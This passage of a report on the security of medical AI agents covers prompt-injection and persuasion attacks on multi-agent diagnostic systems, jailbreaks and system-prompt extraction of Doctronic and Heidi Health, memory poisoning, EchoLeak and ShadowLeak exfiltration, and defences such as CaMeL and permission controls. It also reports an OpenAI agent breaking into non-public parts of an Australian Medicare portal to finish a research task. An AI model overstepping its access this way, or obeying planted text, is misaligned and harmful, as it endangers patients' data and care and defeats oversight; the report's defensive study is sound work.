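A single wrong suggestion can also reduce diagnostic accuracy, depending on when it comes. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, simulated a doctor agent that questions a patient and then consults a specialist. They added a wrong suggestion when the doctor agent's provisional diagnosis was changing most. Across 25 cases, a wrong suggestion during the conversation with the patient cut accuracy from 60% to 32%. In their main comparison, accuracy fell only from 50% to 48%.

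### Can a team catch a planted note?

Developers build medical teams of agents partly because colleagues might outvote a mistaken agent. Suppose a planted note fools each of five agents 20% of the time. If they err independently, it fools a majority only about 6% of the time:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

But if the agents run on the same model and read the same note, they will probably tend to err together. In the extreme case, the note fools all five agents at once 20% of the time, and the vote does not help.

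Sakib and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with two existing research systems. MDAgents rates how complex a case is and assigns it to one agent, a team or several teams. MedAgents recruits specialist agents and combines their analyses into a report, which the agents vote on and revise until they agree. The researchers ran the systems on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and compared both systems with single models.

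The main test used 591 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing examination. Each attack added one passage to the patient's record in favour of a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of the eight attacks gave the model instructions: one pretended that the task was already finished, and the other told the model to adopt a persona that ignores evidence. The other six tried to persuade it:

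- a smooth transition from the case to the wrong answer
- an invented publication
- a consensus among specialists
- an alert from decision-support software
- the opinion of a supposed specialist
- an appeal to logic

The table shows how often a system switched from the right answer to the attacker's. The detector PromptArmor was the best existing defence overall, and the checker is the researchers' own defence.

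| System | No defence | PromptArmor | Checker | Accuracy without an attack: no defence, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 90.9%, 90.5% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% | 89.3%, 89.0% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 90.4%, 90.0% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% | 83.2%, 82.9% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% | 81.4%, 81.2% |

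Teamwork helped a little with Qwen but made results worse with Llama. In MDAgents with Llama, a majority of the team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an attack and almost two thirds under attack. The choice of model mattered more than the teamwork. Llama nearly always followed the two attacks that gave instructions, while MDAgents with Qwen followed the persona attack in only 6.6% of cases.

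The existing defences could stop the instructions but were less effective against persuasion. Even with the best defences, the note about a specialist consensus still changed MDAgents' answer in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. Since every agent read the planted text directly, the experiment does not show whether a deceived agent would have convinced other agents that had read a clean record.

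### Checking judgments against findings

The checker relies on the distinction doctors already make in their notes between observations and interpretations. Observations are what the patient reported and what staff found or measured, while interpretations are the diagnoses, recommendations and other conclusions drawn from them. The defence runs after the team has answered.

1. A small model labels each sentence of the record as an observation or an interpretation.
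2. A larger model checks whether any interpretation supports the team's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the model judges each interpretation using only the observations and its own medical knowledge. It does not see the team's answer, and it must disregard who supposedly made the claim.
4. The defence removes the interpretations that fail, and the team decides again.

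For the newborn exposed to HIV, the checker kept a correct statement about the baby's high risk and removed the false expert consensus. The team then recommended zidovudine again.

The separation prevents planted text from serving as evidence for itself. Without the labelling step, the consensus note succeeded in 33–40% of cases instead of 10%. The checker also cut successful attacks on MDAgents with the medical model MedGemma-27B, from 53.7% to 6.0% in a sample of 100 questions.

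The checker did less well in harder tests. When MDAgents with Qwen wrote free-text recommendations, it only reduced the share of harmful answers from 26.5% to 14.1%. An attacker who could see the system's answer and rewrite the text up to five times succeeded in 27–35% of cases, compared with 54–84% without the checker.

The checker can also remove good advice. On the MedQA questions, adding a true note raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the checker. On the hardest questions in another benchmark, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the checker. The checker keeps a note only if the model can confirm it, so it tends to discard a specialist's opinion on the topics the model knows least about, where that opinion would help most.

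Sakib and colleagues point out that their defence assumes that observations are correct. If an attacker changes a potassium value, the checker will use the false number, so somebody has to check the value at its source. The checker intervened in only about 1% of records without planted text, but those records came from examination questions and benchmarks. A real chart full of clinicians' opinions would give it many more chances to remove something true.

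### Borrowed permissions

In the prescription example, the salesman used the agent's authority to file an order he could not have filed himself. Connected agents can make this kind of misuse harder to notice. For example, suppose a receptionist is allowed to see appointments but not psychiatric notes. She asks the scheduling agent to collect everything relevant to tomorrow's visits, and it passes the request to a records agent with access to whole charts. The records agent returns the notes because the request came from another approved agent. It cannot tell from the scheduling agent's valid token that the receptionist started the request.

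Kearns tested a medical report-writing application whose agents had more access than ordinary users. Attacks aimed at something other than the report, such as disclosing data or misusing a tool, succeeded in 21.7% of attempts. After a redesign that restricted each agent's data and tools, 2.5% succeeded, and no patient record leaked. These figures are exploratory because Kearns grouped the attacks by target after the experiment. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 diagnosis. Restricting permissions could not prevent that because the agent needed permission to write the diagnosis.

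An attacker can also impersonate someone with authority. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher changed a chat display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel the researcher had already used with the agent, the agent detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the false name. The researcher then got it to delete its stored files and hand over administrative access. In a later test, the same trick made an agent send a false accusation about a named person to all its e-mail contacts.

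The same attack could work in a hospital if an agent trusted the name shown in a staff messaging system. One refusal would offer little protection if the attacker could start another conversation or try another agent. Agreement between agents is also weak protection. When a researcher e-mailed two agents to say that somebody had stolen their owner's chat account, both asked that account for confirmation and reassured each other. The account had not been stolen, but a thief using it would have given them the same answer.

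### A false note travels with the patient

A false note can spread through health-record exchange even when the agents are not directly connected. The following invented continuation of the prescription example shows how this might happen.

1. The practice's agent summarises the salesman's fax and writes in the chart that the patient takes diclofenac every day.
2. Another program turns the sentence into a coded entry on her medication list.
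3. She goes to hospital, which requests her records from the practice. The entry arrives in the standard FHIR format alongside her genuine prescriptions.
4. The hospital's agent includes diclofenac in the discharge summary.
5. The summary returns to the practice, where it looks like independent confirmation of the original entry.

If the practice later deletes its entry, the hospital's copy remains and may return to the practice with the hospital's next letter. A pharmacist or doctor who asks the patient what she takes can stop the spread. Mistakes in medication lists also spread without AI, but an agent that copies them automatically gives people fewer chances to notice them.

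This sequence is an inference, but each step is plausible because clinical notes already contain copied text. Sakib and colleagues' checker might not stop it either. It classifies a recommendation to take diclofenac as an interpretation, but a statement that the patient already takes the drug as an observation. Once the false advice is recorded in the patient's history as a drug she takes, the checker would use it as evidence.

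### One supplier, many hospitals

Many hospitals may use the same connector, model or reference library. An attacker who takes control of a connector can change the tools it offers or their descriptions, and each customer's agent then reads the new text as part of its own tool definitions. In a related technique, tool squatting, an attacker registers a tool under a deceptive name or description so that agents choose it. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* examines tool squatting outside medicine.

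Kearns names a malicious connector as a threat but did not test one. In the original application, the agent received every tool that a connector offered, so an attacker could have added a harmful one. The redesign allows only the tools on a fixed list, but it would not detect a change to what a permitted tool does. To detect such changes, the hospital would have to record each tool's exact definition when approving it and reject any later change.

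A model supplier can pass on poisoned training data or altered weights in the same way, and a false dose in a shared drug library could reach every agent that looks it up. The poisoning experiments described earlier support these individual steps, but they tested attacks on single models and libraries, so spread to many hospitals is still an inference.

An attack may come through the supplier's own agents. *Caging the Agents* describes an audit of nine agents at a health technology company whose subsidiaries serve major hospital networks. One agent's start-up file contained 12 access keys, including one for the service where the company keeps its code. If that key allowed changes to the code, an attacker who stole it might have reached the company's customers through an ordinary software update. Any program on another agent's machine could read all that agent's credentials, and the company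 had secured some machines better than others. The company fixed the serious problems, and the paper does not report that anyone exploited them. The paper's author is an executive at the company, so the account is not independent, though he had little reason to exaggerate the company's failings.

A shared supplier can leave the average number of compromised hospitals unchanged but cause them all to be compromised at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each run a separate connector with a 1% chance of compromise per year. On average, one hospital is affected each year. If they all share one connector with the same 1% chance, the average is still one per year, but all 100 are affected together, about once every 100 years. When that happens, a hospital may be unable to send patients to its neighbours, because they have the same problem. The shared connector is also a more attractive target, so its chance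 of compromise may be higher than 1%. However, the supplier can withdraw a faulty connector from all its customers at once, although each hospital would still have to find the orders and chart entries that its agents made while the connector was in use.

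## What has happened outside the laboratory?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of someone harming a patient or stealing medical records by attacking a health AI agent. However, researchers have found serious flaws in products that clinicians and patients use. A meeting assistant has also leaked patients' details without being attacked, and an AI company's agent has entered a government health portal without permission.

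| Kind of case | Known examples | Patient data exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers found a flaw | Doctronic, Heidi Health, an unnamed AI scribe, Microsoft 365 Copilot | No theft reported |
| A tool leaked data with no attacker | Otter at an Ontario hospital | Details of seven patients |
| An agent broke into a system | OpenAI's agent on an Australian Medicare portal | None, according to OpenAI |
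| Somebody attacked patients through a health AI agent | None confirmed | – |

### Altered advice in a doctor's briefing

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a public medical chatbot. In January 2026 its software also began renewing prescriptions in Utah, under a state pilot that starts with physician review and is designed to later work without a doctor's sign-off. The security firm Mindgard tested the public chatbot that month. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes how researchers got the chatbot to recite about 60 pages of its hidden instructions, which revealed when the model's training data ended. They then gave it a fake notice from an invented regulator, dated after that point, which tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin. The chatbot accepted the notice as an update to its knowledge.

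The researchers next posed as a patient with chronic back pain, asked only for the standard dose and requested a video consultation. Before a consultation, Doctronic's software writes the physician a SOAP note, a standard summary that ends with an assessment and a plan. The note recommended the tripled dose. It looked like the software's own advice, and nothing in it showed that the patient had supplied the figure.

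The software also stored the note and added it to the model's hidden instructions in the patient's later chats. Even if a user deleted the manipulated conversation, the false dose could appear in a new one as part of the medical history. This is memory poisoning in a commercial product, although the experiment affected only the account the researchers were using. To mislead the chatbot about another patient, an attacker would need access to that person's account, as a relative might have.

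MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) reports that Doctronic and Utah's AI office both said the chatbot Mindgard tested was not the system in the pilot. According to Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, the Utah system can only renew existing prescriptions, from a list of 190 drugs, and cannot change a dose. He told Axios (*Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, 2026) that all of the company's programmes exclude controlled drugs such as OxyContin and that outside Utah a licensed physician reviews every prescription.

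If Pavelle is right, the OxyContin result could not have produced a renewal in Utah. Mindgard's founder replied that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed, so the public has to rely on the company and the state to confirm it. Mindgard did not request any prescriptions or test whether a physician would follow the false note. Its experiment shows that a patient could put false guidance into a doctor's briefing, where it looked trustworthy. A plausible change to an ordinary drug is the more realistic danger, because a doctor would probably question an unusual opioid dose.

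It is also unclear how much of a patient's chart the Utah system reads. Pavelle said that it gets the patient's medication list from their medical records, while MedCity News also describes a check against the state's prescription database. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was still considering whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing EHR (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). An agent that reads less of the chart gives an attacker fewer places to plant text, but it may miss a blood result that makes a renewal unsafe.

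Utah's medical licensing board urged the state in April to suspend the pilot (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026). The board's objection was broader than prompt injection. It warned that automated renewals bypass clinical safeguards, according to Medical Economics (2026), which found the programme still running in late May.

### A scribe that agreed to diagnose

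Heidi Health sells a scribe that turns consultations into clinical notes. New Zealand has introduced it in emergency departments nationwide, giving more than 1,250 clinicians access. Its case shows how vendors and researchers can disagree about what counts as a security flaw, although the scribe is not an agent in the sense used here. Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* describes how researchers used three prompts to make the scribe reveal its hidden instructions, rewrite them without the restrictions and adopt the new version. The scribe had refused to diagnose an invented patient with fatigue, indigestion and several risk factors for heart disease, but it diagnosed her after the jailbreak.

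Heidi called Mindgard's account "an overclaim", according to the Otago Daily Times' *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*. Heidi said the test had exposed no patient data, that people can do the same to any general-purpose model, and that it had found and fixed the problem itself before Mindgard contacted it. Mindgard confirmed on 1 March 2026 that the original attack no longer worked and published its account on 18 March.

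Heidi's reply is persuasive about outside attackers. The person typing was a logged-in user, and a clinician who wants a machine's diagnosis can get one from an ordinary chatbot. Mindgard's stronger point is about regulation. New Zealand treated the scribe as an administrative tool because it was not supposed to diagnose, but part of what kept it from diagnosing was a written instruction that a user could remove.

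### An unnamed scribe and Microsoft's Copilot

A more serious claim about another scribe has less evidence behind it. HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, says in *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) that it found a way into an AI scribe used for more than two million patients a week. An attacker would hide instructions in a referral letter or another record that a clinician later imports. The model would then write material that exploited a flaw in the service that creates the scribe's PDFs. That service could read internal files, including passwords for the vendor's cloud accounts and databases. HiddenLayer says the flaw also exposed connections to major EHR systems and two weeks of recorded consultations.

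Hospitals have most reason to fear attacks in which the attacker need only supply a document, and this would be the closest known example if HiddenLayer's account is accurate. But HiddenLayer does not name the product, quote a reply from its vendor or say whether anyone fixed the flaw. It uses the word "breach" without reporting that an attacker stole anything. Each step is plausible, and much of the damage would have come from ordinary security mistakes. The PDF service accepted the model's output without checking it and had access to passwords it did not need.

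The Copilot flaw is much better documented, although it was not specific to health care. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an organisation's e-mail and documents. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could send an e-mail that made Copilot retrieve other data and encode it in a request the outsider could observe. The victim did not have to click anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives severity scores of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's vulnerability database, on the standard ten-point scale. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers.

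The subtitle of *EchoLeak* (2025) calls the attack the first "real-world" case of its kind. The product was real and widely used, but the attack was demonstrated under controlled conditions. BJGP Life reports a stronger version of Microsoft's assurance, that no customers were affected. This is harder to establish than the absence of known exploitation, because a company can count only the attacks it detects.

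### A meeting assistant in Ontario

The best-documented leak of patient data by an AI tool involved no attacker. The physician whose Otter account recorded the Ontario hospital meeting had left the hospital in June 2023. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), he still had an invitation because he had used his personal e-mail address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser had never removed him. When he installed Otter on his own device in September 2024, it found the meeting in his calendar, joined on 23 September and recorded the discussion without notice.

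Afterwards it sent an e-mail, addressed to 65 people, with a summary and access to a transcript. These contained patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. It is not known how many people read the e-mail. The hospital was told by 53 of them that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

The hospital asked the former physician to have Otter delete the recording, but he did not respond. More than a year after the meeting, the commissioner's office told the hospital to make the request to Otter directly. The hospital had already cancelled the tool's invitation and blocked such tools on its network. An old calendar entry had given the tool access, and its normal function was to share what it recorded.

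### An agent inside a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent used an unreleased model that OpenAI was running in an internal training and evaluation environment. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the agent's task was to investigate public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. When the agent had difficulty obtaining the figures, it got into non-public parts of the system, ran commands there and saved files.

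The main dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*:

- **18 June:** The agent reached the non-public statistics.
- **August:** OpenAI learned of the intrusion while reviewing training incidents. It had begun the review after its agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face.
- **10 September:** OpenAI notified the government by writing to a publicly available e-mail address.
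- **Late September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public.
- **6 October:** OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

OpenAI said the agent had reached no personal health records or sensitive data. Dinheiro Vivo reports that the agent also viewed credentials, which can be sensitive because they may give access to other systems, so the two accounts do not fully agree. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the portal was one of at least five federal and state government websites where OpenAI's agents had reached data, some of it non-public. Kwon told the hearing that the intrusion was "not super-sophisticated" and that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner.

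In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, OpenAI says that it now monitors models in real time during training tests and that it alerted New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. The Australian government later accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Albanese called the intrusion minor, and the federal police had opened no criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

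The agent in the Medicare case took unauthorised steps to finish an ordinary research task. It was not a health AI agent in a hospital, and no planted text misled it. A hospital therefore has to protect its records against other organisations' agents as well as people. It may also have to consider whether its own agent might try another route if it cannot obtain a laboratory result through the permitted tool. The case does not show how likely that is.

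### Attackers still have easier methods

The large recent thefts of health records did not depend on AI agents. Attackers have little reason to develop a prompt injection when they can take documents through an ordinary security hole. In December 2025, hackers compromised more than 400,000 documents at Manage My Health, a patient portal in New Zealand. The country's privacy commissioner found that the company and the national health service had lacked adequate security controls, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Manage My Health breach*. A report from his office treats AI as an emerging risk that could worsen existing weaknesses.

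Marketers have hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. This is the closest to malicious use in practice, but it is not known to have harmed any patient.

Gluckstein's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* reports that about 5,000 Ontario physicians use AI scribes and that provincial officials say they have received no reports of patient harm linked to them. The officials also point out that physicians must review the notes. This is mildly reassuring about common, obvious errors, but it is much weaker evidence about deliberate manipulation, which an attacker would design to get past the reviewer.

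### Why missing reports are weak evidence

An attack enters the public record only if somebody notices the damage, traces it to the agent and discloses it. In both real incidents, the victims learned what had happened from a message sent by the tool or its developer, which a competent attacker would not send. The Ontario hospital found out because Otter e-mailed the participants. In the Australian case, Kwon agreed that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written to the agency that runs Medicare.

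An organisation's own logs may not show that an agent has leaked data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. Researchers sent an e-mail to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, with hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and send it to the attacker by visiting a web address that contained it. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the request might never have appeared in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring software. A hospital using an agent that runs on its supplier's servers would depend on the supplier to detect such a theft.

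Even when an attack causes a visible error, such as a patient receiving the wrong drug, investigators will probably suspect a clinician's mistake or an ordinary error by the model. To distinguish these from an injection, they need the exact text the model read. In the Doctronic test, a user could delete the conversation that contained the false notice, and the remaining SOAP note would look like routine advice. Unless the company had kept a copy of the chat, an investigator might have found the wrong dose but not the false notice.

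Companies also have reasons not to disclose incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that, as of late 2026, AI companies in Australia could still decide whether to disclose intrusions by their agents. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI did not disclose that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Most have not been named publicly, so outsiders cannot tell how many work in health care.

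Researchers who report a flaw do not always reach someone who can deal with it. When Mindgard sent its findings to Doctronic, the company's support system automatically closed the ticket, and closed it again after Mindgard objected. Heidi first replied that it did not engage with unsolicited reports, though its security team asked for the details the same day. Heidi Health (2026) has since published a policy that welcomes responsible disclosure. The policy is marked version 1.0 and dated March 2026, the month Mindgard published its findings.

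Legal duties to report breaches do not guarantee prompt reporting. The Ontario hospital informed the privacy commissioner and the patients 12 weeks after the meeting. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports a national audit's finding that Services Australia, which operates the Medicare portal, processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025. The agency holds information on about 27.5 million people, according to the Australian National Audit Office. Documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra over the OpenAI intrusion.

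Finally, few hospitals have had agents in live use for long. Suppose 100 hospitals each run an agent for a year and the public hears of no successful attack. If every success became public, a yearly risk above 3% per hospital would be unlikely, because at 3% the chance of such silence is only about 5%:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

Now suppose that only one success in 20 becomes public. The same silence would then be just as compatible with a yearly risk of 60%:

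(1 − 0.60 × 1/20)¹⁰⁰ = 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

The figure of one in 20 is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real share. The calculation also assumes that the hospitals are independent. If they all use the same supplier, a quiet year at 100 hospitals may provide little more evidence than a quiet year at one.

The lack of reports is better evidence against some attacks than others. If criminals had stolen millions of records through an agent, the theft would probably have become public, because they might have tried to sell the data or demanded a ransom. A few altered charts or fraudulent prescriptions could easily remain hidden. A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence than an absence of complaints, even when a company is checking its own models. Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts from its models and found no similar intrusions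 into Australian government websites.

The published list of flaws has its own biases. Mindgard and HiddenLayer sell protection against the problems they describe, which gives them a reason to emphasise the most alarming results. They can also test only the systems they can reach, such as Doctronic's public chatbot. The agents with the most access to patients' records work inside hospitals' EHRs, normally behind a staff login, so outside researchers are least able to examine them.

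## Which controls around the model limit the damage?

Hospitals cannot count on a model or a detector to stop every injection, so they need to limit what an agent can do after one succeeds. They can do this without changing the model, by restricting what it can read, change and send. Most of these restrictions are ordinary programs with fixed rules, so instructions hidden in a letter cannot override them. Ngo and colleagues point out that well-designed tools make part of the safety problem a matter of conventional software design rather than of a model's unpredictable behaviour. Each control limits only some kinds of harm. For example, a rule that keeps patient data inside the hospital does not prevent a wrong dose.

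### Permissions, identities and fixed rules

For a prescription renewal, the record system could issue an access token that covers one patient, allows the agent to read only that patient's medication list and blood results, and expires after ten minutes. An instruction to fetch another patient's chart would fail, and a thief who copied the token would have little time to use it. The time limit gives less protection against prompt injection, because a misled agent acts within seconds, before the token expires. A token also cannot prevent misuse of the permissions it grants, such as the permission to place new orders that the practice's renewal token included.

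The software that starts the task should set the patient and the permissions before the agent reads any outside content. If the agent could request its own access tokens, a planted instruction could make it request one with broader permissions.

Kearns recommends treating agents as a new kind of user, with the same access controls and logging as people. When an agent uses a doctor's login, its orders appear under her name. If the agent has its own account, the hospital can identify its orders and switch it off without locking out the doctor. But the account alone does not show who the agent is acting for. To stop a receptionist from obtaining psychiatric notes through a scheduling agent, the record system has to identify both the agent and the person, and allow only actions that each of them is permitted to take.

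A rule checker is a program between the agent and the record system that inspects every tool call before it runs. The simple version Kearns tested blocks any tool that is not on the agent's list of allowed tools. Seven attacks that misused a tool in the original application failed after he added this list and other controls. In six of them, the model still attempted the forbidden call and the list blocked it. A stricter checker could also inspect the contents of a call and, for instance, refuse any dose above a set maximum. Somebody has to write and maintain each rule, though, and a wrong dose below the maximum would still pass.

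### A test on a medical report-writing application

Kearns ran his experiment in May and June 2026 on an application that writes hospital reports, including reports on patients with suspected Covid-19. In the original version, a single agent had every tool and reused one conversation for all users, so one user's injection could retrieve another patient's report. The user's computer also held an editable copy of the request to the model.

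The redesign followed TRiSM (trust, risk and security management), a framework from the research firm Gartner. Kearns divided the work among specialised agents, gave each only the data and tools for its part, and started a new conversation for each request. The server now assembled the request itself. A detector compared incoming text with 55 known injection phrases, and another check scanned the output for unauthorised tool calls.

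He tested five small, cheap models on invented patients, with 20 attack scenarios for each of three routes. One route was the editable request on the user's computer, where 59% of attacks on the original design succeeded. The redesign removed this route, so he did not retest it. The other two routes were free-text fields in the clinical record, where the success rate fell from 42% to 25%, and entries in a library of reference X-rays, where it fell from 31% to 10%. The table divides the attacks on these two routes by goal.

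| Goal of the attack | Trials per version | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the Covid-19 result through clinical fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Change the Covid-19 result through the library | 50 | 48% | 20% |
| Disclose patient data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 40% | 0% |

The controls worked well against attacks that needed a tool or data the redesign withheld, but they barely helped against false facts in the clinical fields. Two fake physicians' notes with instructions to give a particular Covid-19 probability succeeded against all five models in both versions of the system. Kearns did not record enough to confirm the reason, but he suggests that clinical fields remained dangerous because their text goes straight to the report-writing agent, while library text first passes through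 another agent that returns it in a fixed format.

It is also unclear which controls stopped the most attacks. Of the 43 attacks that succeeded against the original but not the redesign, the detector can account for at most 6 and the tool list for another 6. Kearns could not attribute the remaining 31, partly because the output check kept no log of its decisions. Five attacks succeeded only against the redesign, possibly by chance, since he ran each scenario once per model and version.

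The original application was unusually weak, so some of the improvement came from correcting basic mistakes. Kearns also scored every attack himself, knowing which version he was scoring, and did not let attackers adapt to the finished defences. Still, tool misuse disappeared while false diagnoses mostly remained, and these problems do not easily explain such a large difference.

He proposes, but has not tested, having ordinary software insert the Covid-19 probability after the model has finished writing and flag any sentence that contradicts it. The probability came from Covid-Net, an image classifier that does not generate text, but it passed through the report-writing model, where planted text could change it. The remedy would protect results that have a trustworthy source outside the language model, but not a diagnosis that depends on the patient's own account of her symptoms.

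### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text should not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that try to prevent this by making the agent somewhat less flexible.

In the simplest design, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A portal assistant built this way could send a patient the link to her test results but could not discuss them. In a second design, separate copies of a model each read one document and return only a number or a yes or no. Malicious instructions in one letter could falsify the answer for that letter but could not affect how the system reads the others. A third design turns the user's message into a request such as a database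 search, then removes the message so that it cannot also influence the wording of the reply.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows more varied tasks. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts as two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan. Suppose a nurse asks an agent to send a patient's latest potassium result to the doctor who wrote the referral letter.

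1. The privileged model reads the nurse's request and a description of the available tools. It does not see the letter.
2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the letter, extract the doctor's e-mail address, fetch the potassium result and send it to that address.
3. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model does not see what they return.
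4. The quarantined model reads the letter and returns the address. It has no tools of its own.
5. The interpreter stores the address and the potassium result with tags, called capabilities, that record where each value came from and who may read it.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the hospital's security policies to the call and its tags, and allows or denies it.

If an attacker plants an instruction in the letter, such as one to e-mail the whole chart to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return text. The program's steps stay the same, and none of them sends the chart. The attacker can still make the model return his address instead of the doctor's, so that the program would send him the result. A policy can prevent this by allowing the result to be sent only to people its tag lists as permitted readers.

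The tags matter because separating the two models alone does not prevent leaks. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply that the plan then sends. When the interpreter tags the notes as private, it also treats any answer derived from them as private.

A plan can also leak information through the conditions under which it acts. If it sends an appointment reminder only to patients with a positive HIV test, the reminder reveals the result even though it contains no private text. The same paper shows that tags that track the data but not these conditions do not protect every plan.

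CaMeL cannot detect false statements in a letter. If the nurse asks for a summary and the letter falsely reports that the patient takes diclofenac, the summary may repeat the error without breaking any policy. As Kearns notes, researchers have rarely tested such designs in clinical applications, where false content may be the greater danger.

### CaMeL's results and a gap between agents

The available results come from AgentDojo, a general test of agents that use tools, and its extensions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Kearns describes the same work more cautiously, saying that it solves most tasks with provable security but with some loss of usefulness.

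*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended AgentDojo to teams in which one agent gives tasks to others. Across five language models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately. The tests used no security policies, so these figures show how well CaMeL protects an agent's choice of actions, but not whether it would stop an attacker from stealing the potassium result by changing an address.

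The 0.2% figure offers little reassurance against an attacker who looks for the gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on a messaging service. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third. Because an agent treats requests from whoever gives it tasks as trusted, the third agent's privileged model treated the planted text as part of a genuine instruction. It wrote a program that also e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

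The researchers closed this gap by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, which reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. The extended system completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest with the best ones. A hospital that connects agents from several vendors would need all of them to support the same separation.

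### Limits on where data can go

A network rule can block every connection except those to approved addresses. This stops an attacker from getting patient data sent to his own server, even if the agent obeys his instructions. The rule fails when the attacker can also use one of the approved services. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of e-mail. If the network permits it, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. The hospital therefore has to restrict the recipients as well as the service, both for e-mail and for messages through the patient portal.

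*Caging the Agents* presents a zero-trust design from March 2026 that combines such network limits with three other layers. Zero trust means that no user or program gets access merely because it is already inside the network. The table compares the full design with the controls in the version of 9 March.

| Layer | Full design | In place on 9 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A sandbox filters each agent's requests to the operating system | Separate user accounts |
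| Passwords and keys | A neighbouring program holds them and makes requests for the agent | Files with restricted access |
| Network | Each agent can reach only listed addresses | Filtering of website names, with logs of outgoing traffic |
| Model input | A trusted wrapper identifies the sender, and labels mark outside text | Written rules in the agent's instructions |

The paper's summary describes the four layers as deployed, but a later table lists the full version as a target. The summary also refers to a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps cover 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March. The company mainly measured the condition of its machines, in the audit that found the exposed access keys. Several moderate problems from that audit remained open. The paper reports no attack success rates from before or after the changes.

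The paper claims direct protection against nine of the eleven behaviours that Shapira and colleagues documented in their connected agents. It bases this claim on matching each behaviour to a defensive layer in theory, and the nine seem to include a case of helpful cooperation that needed no defence.

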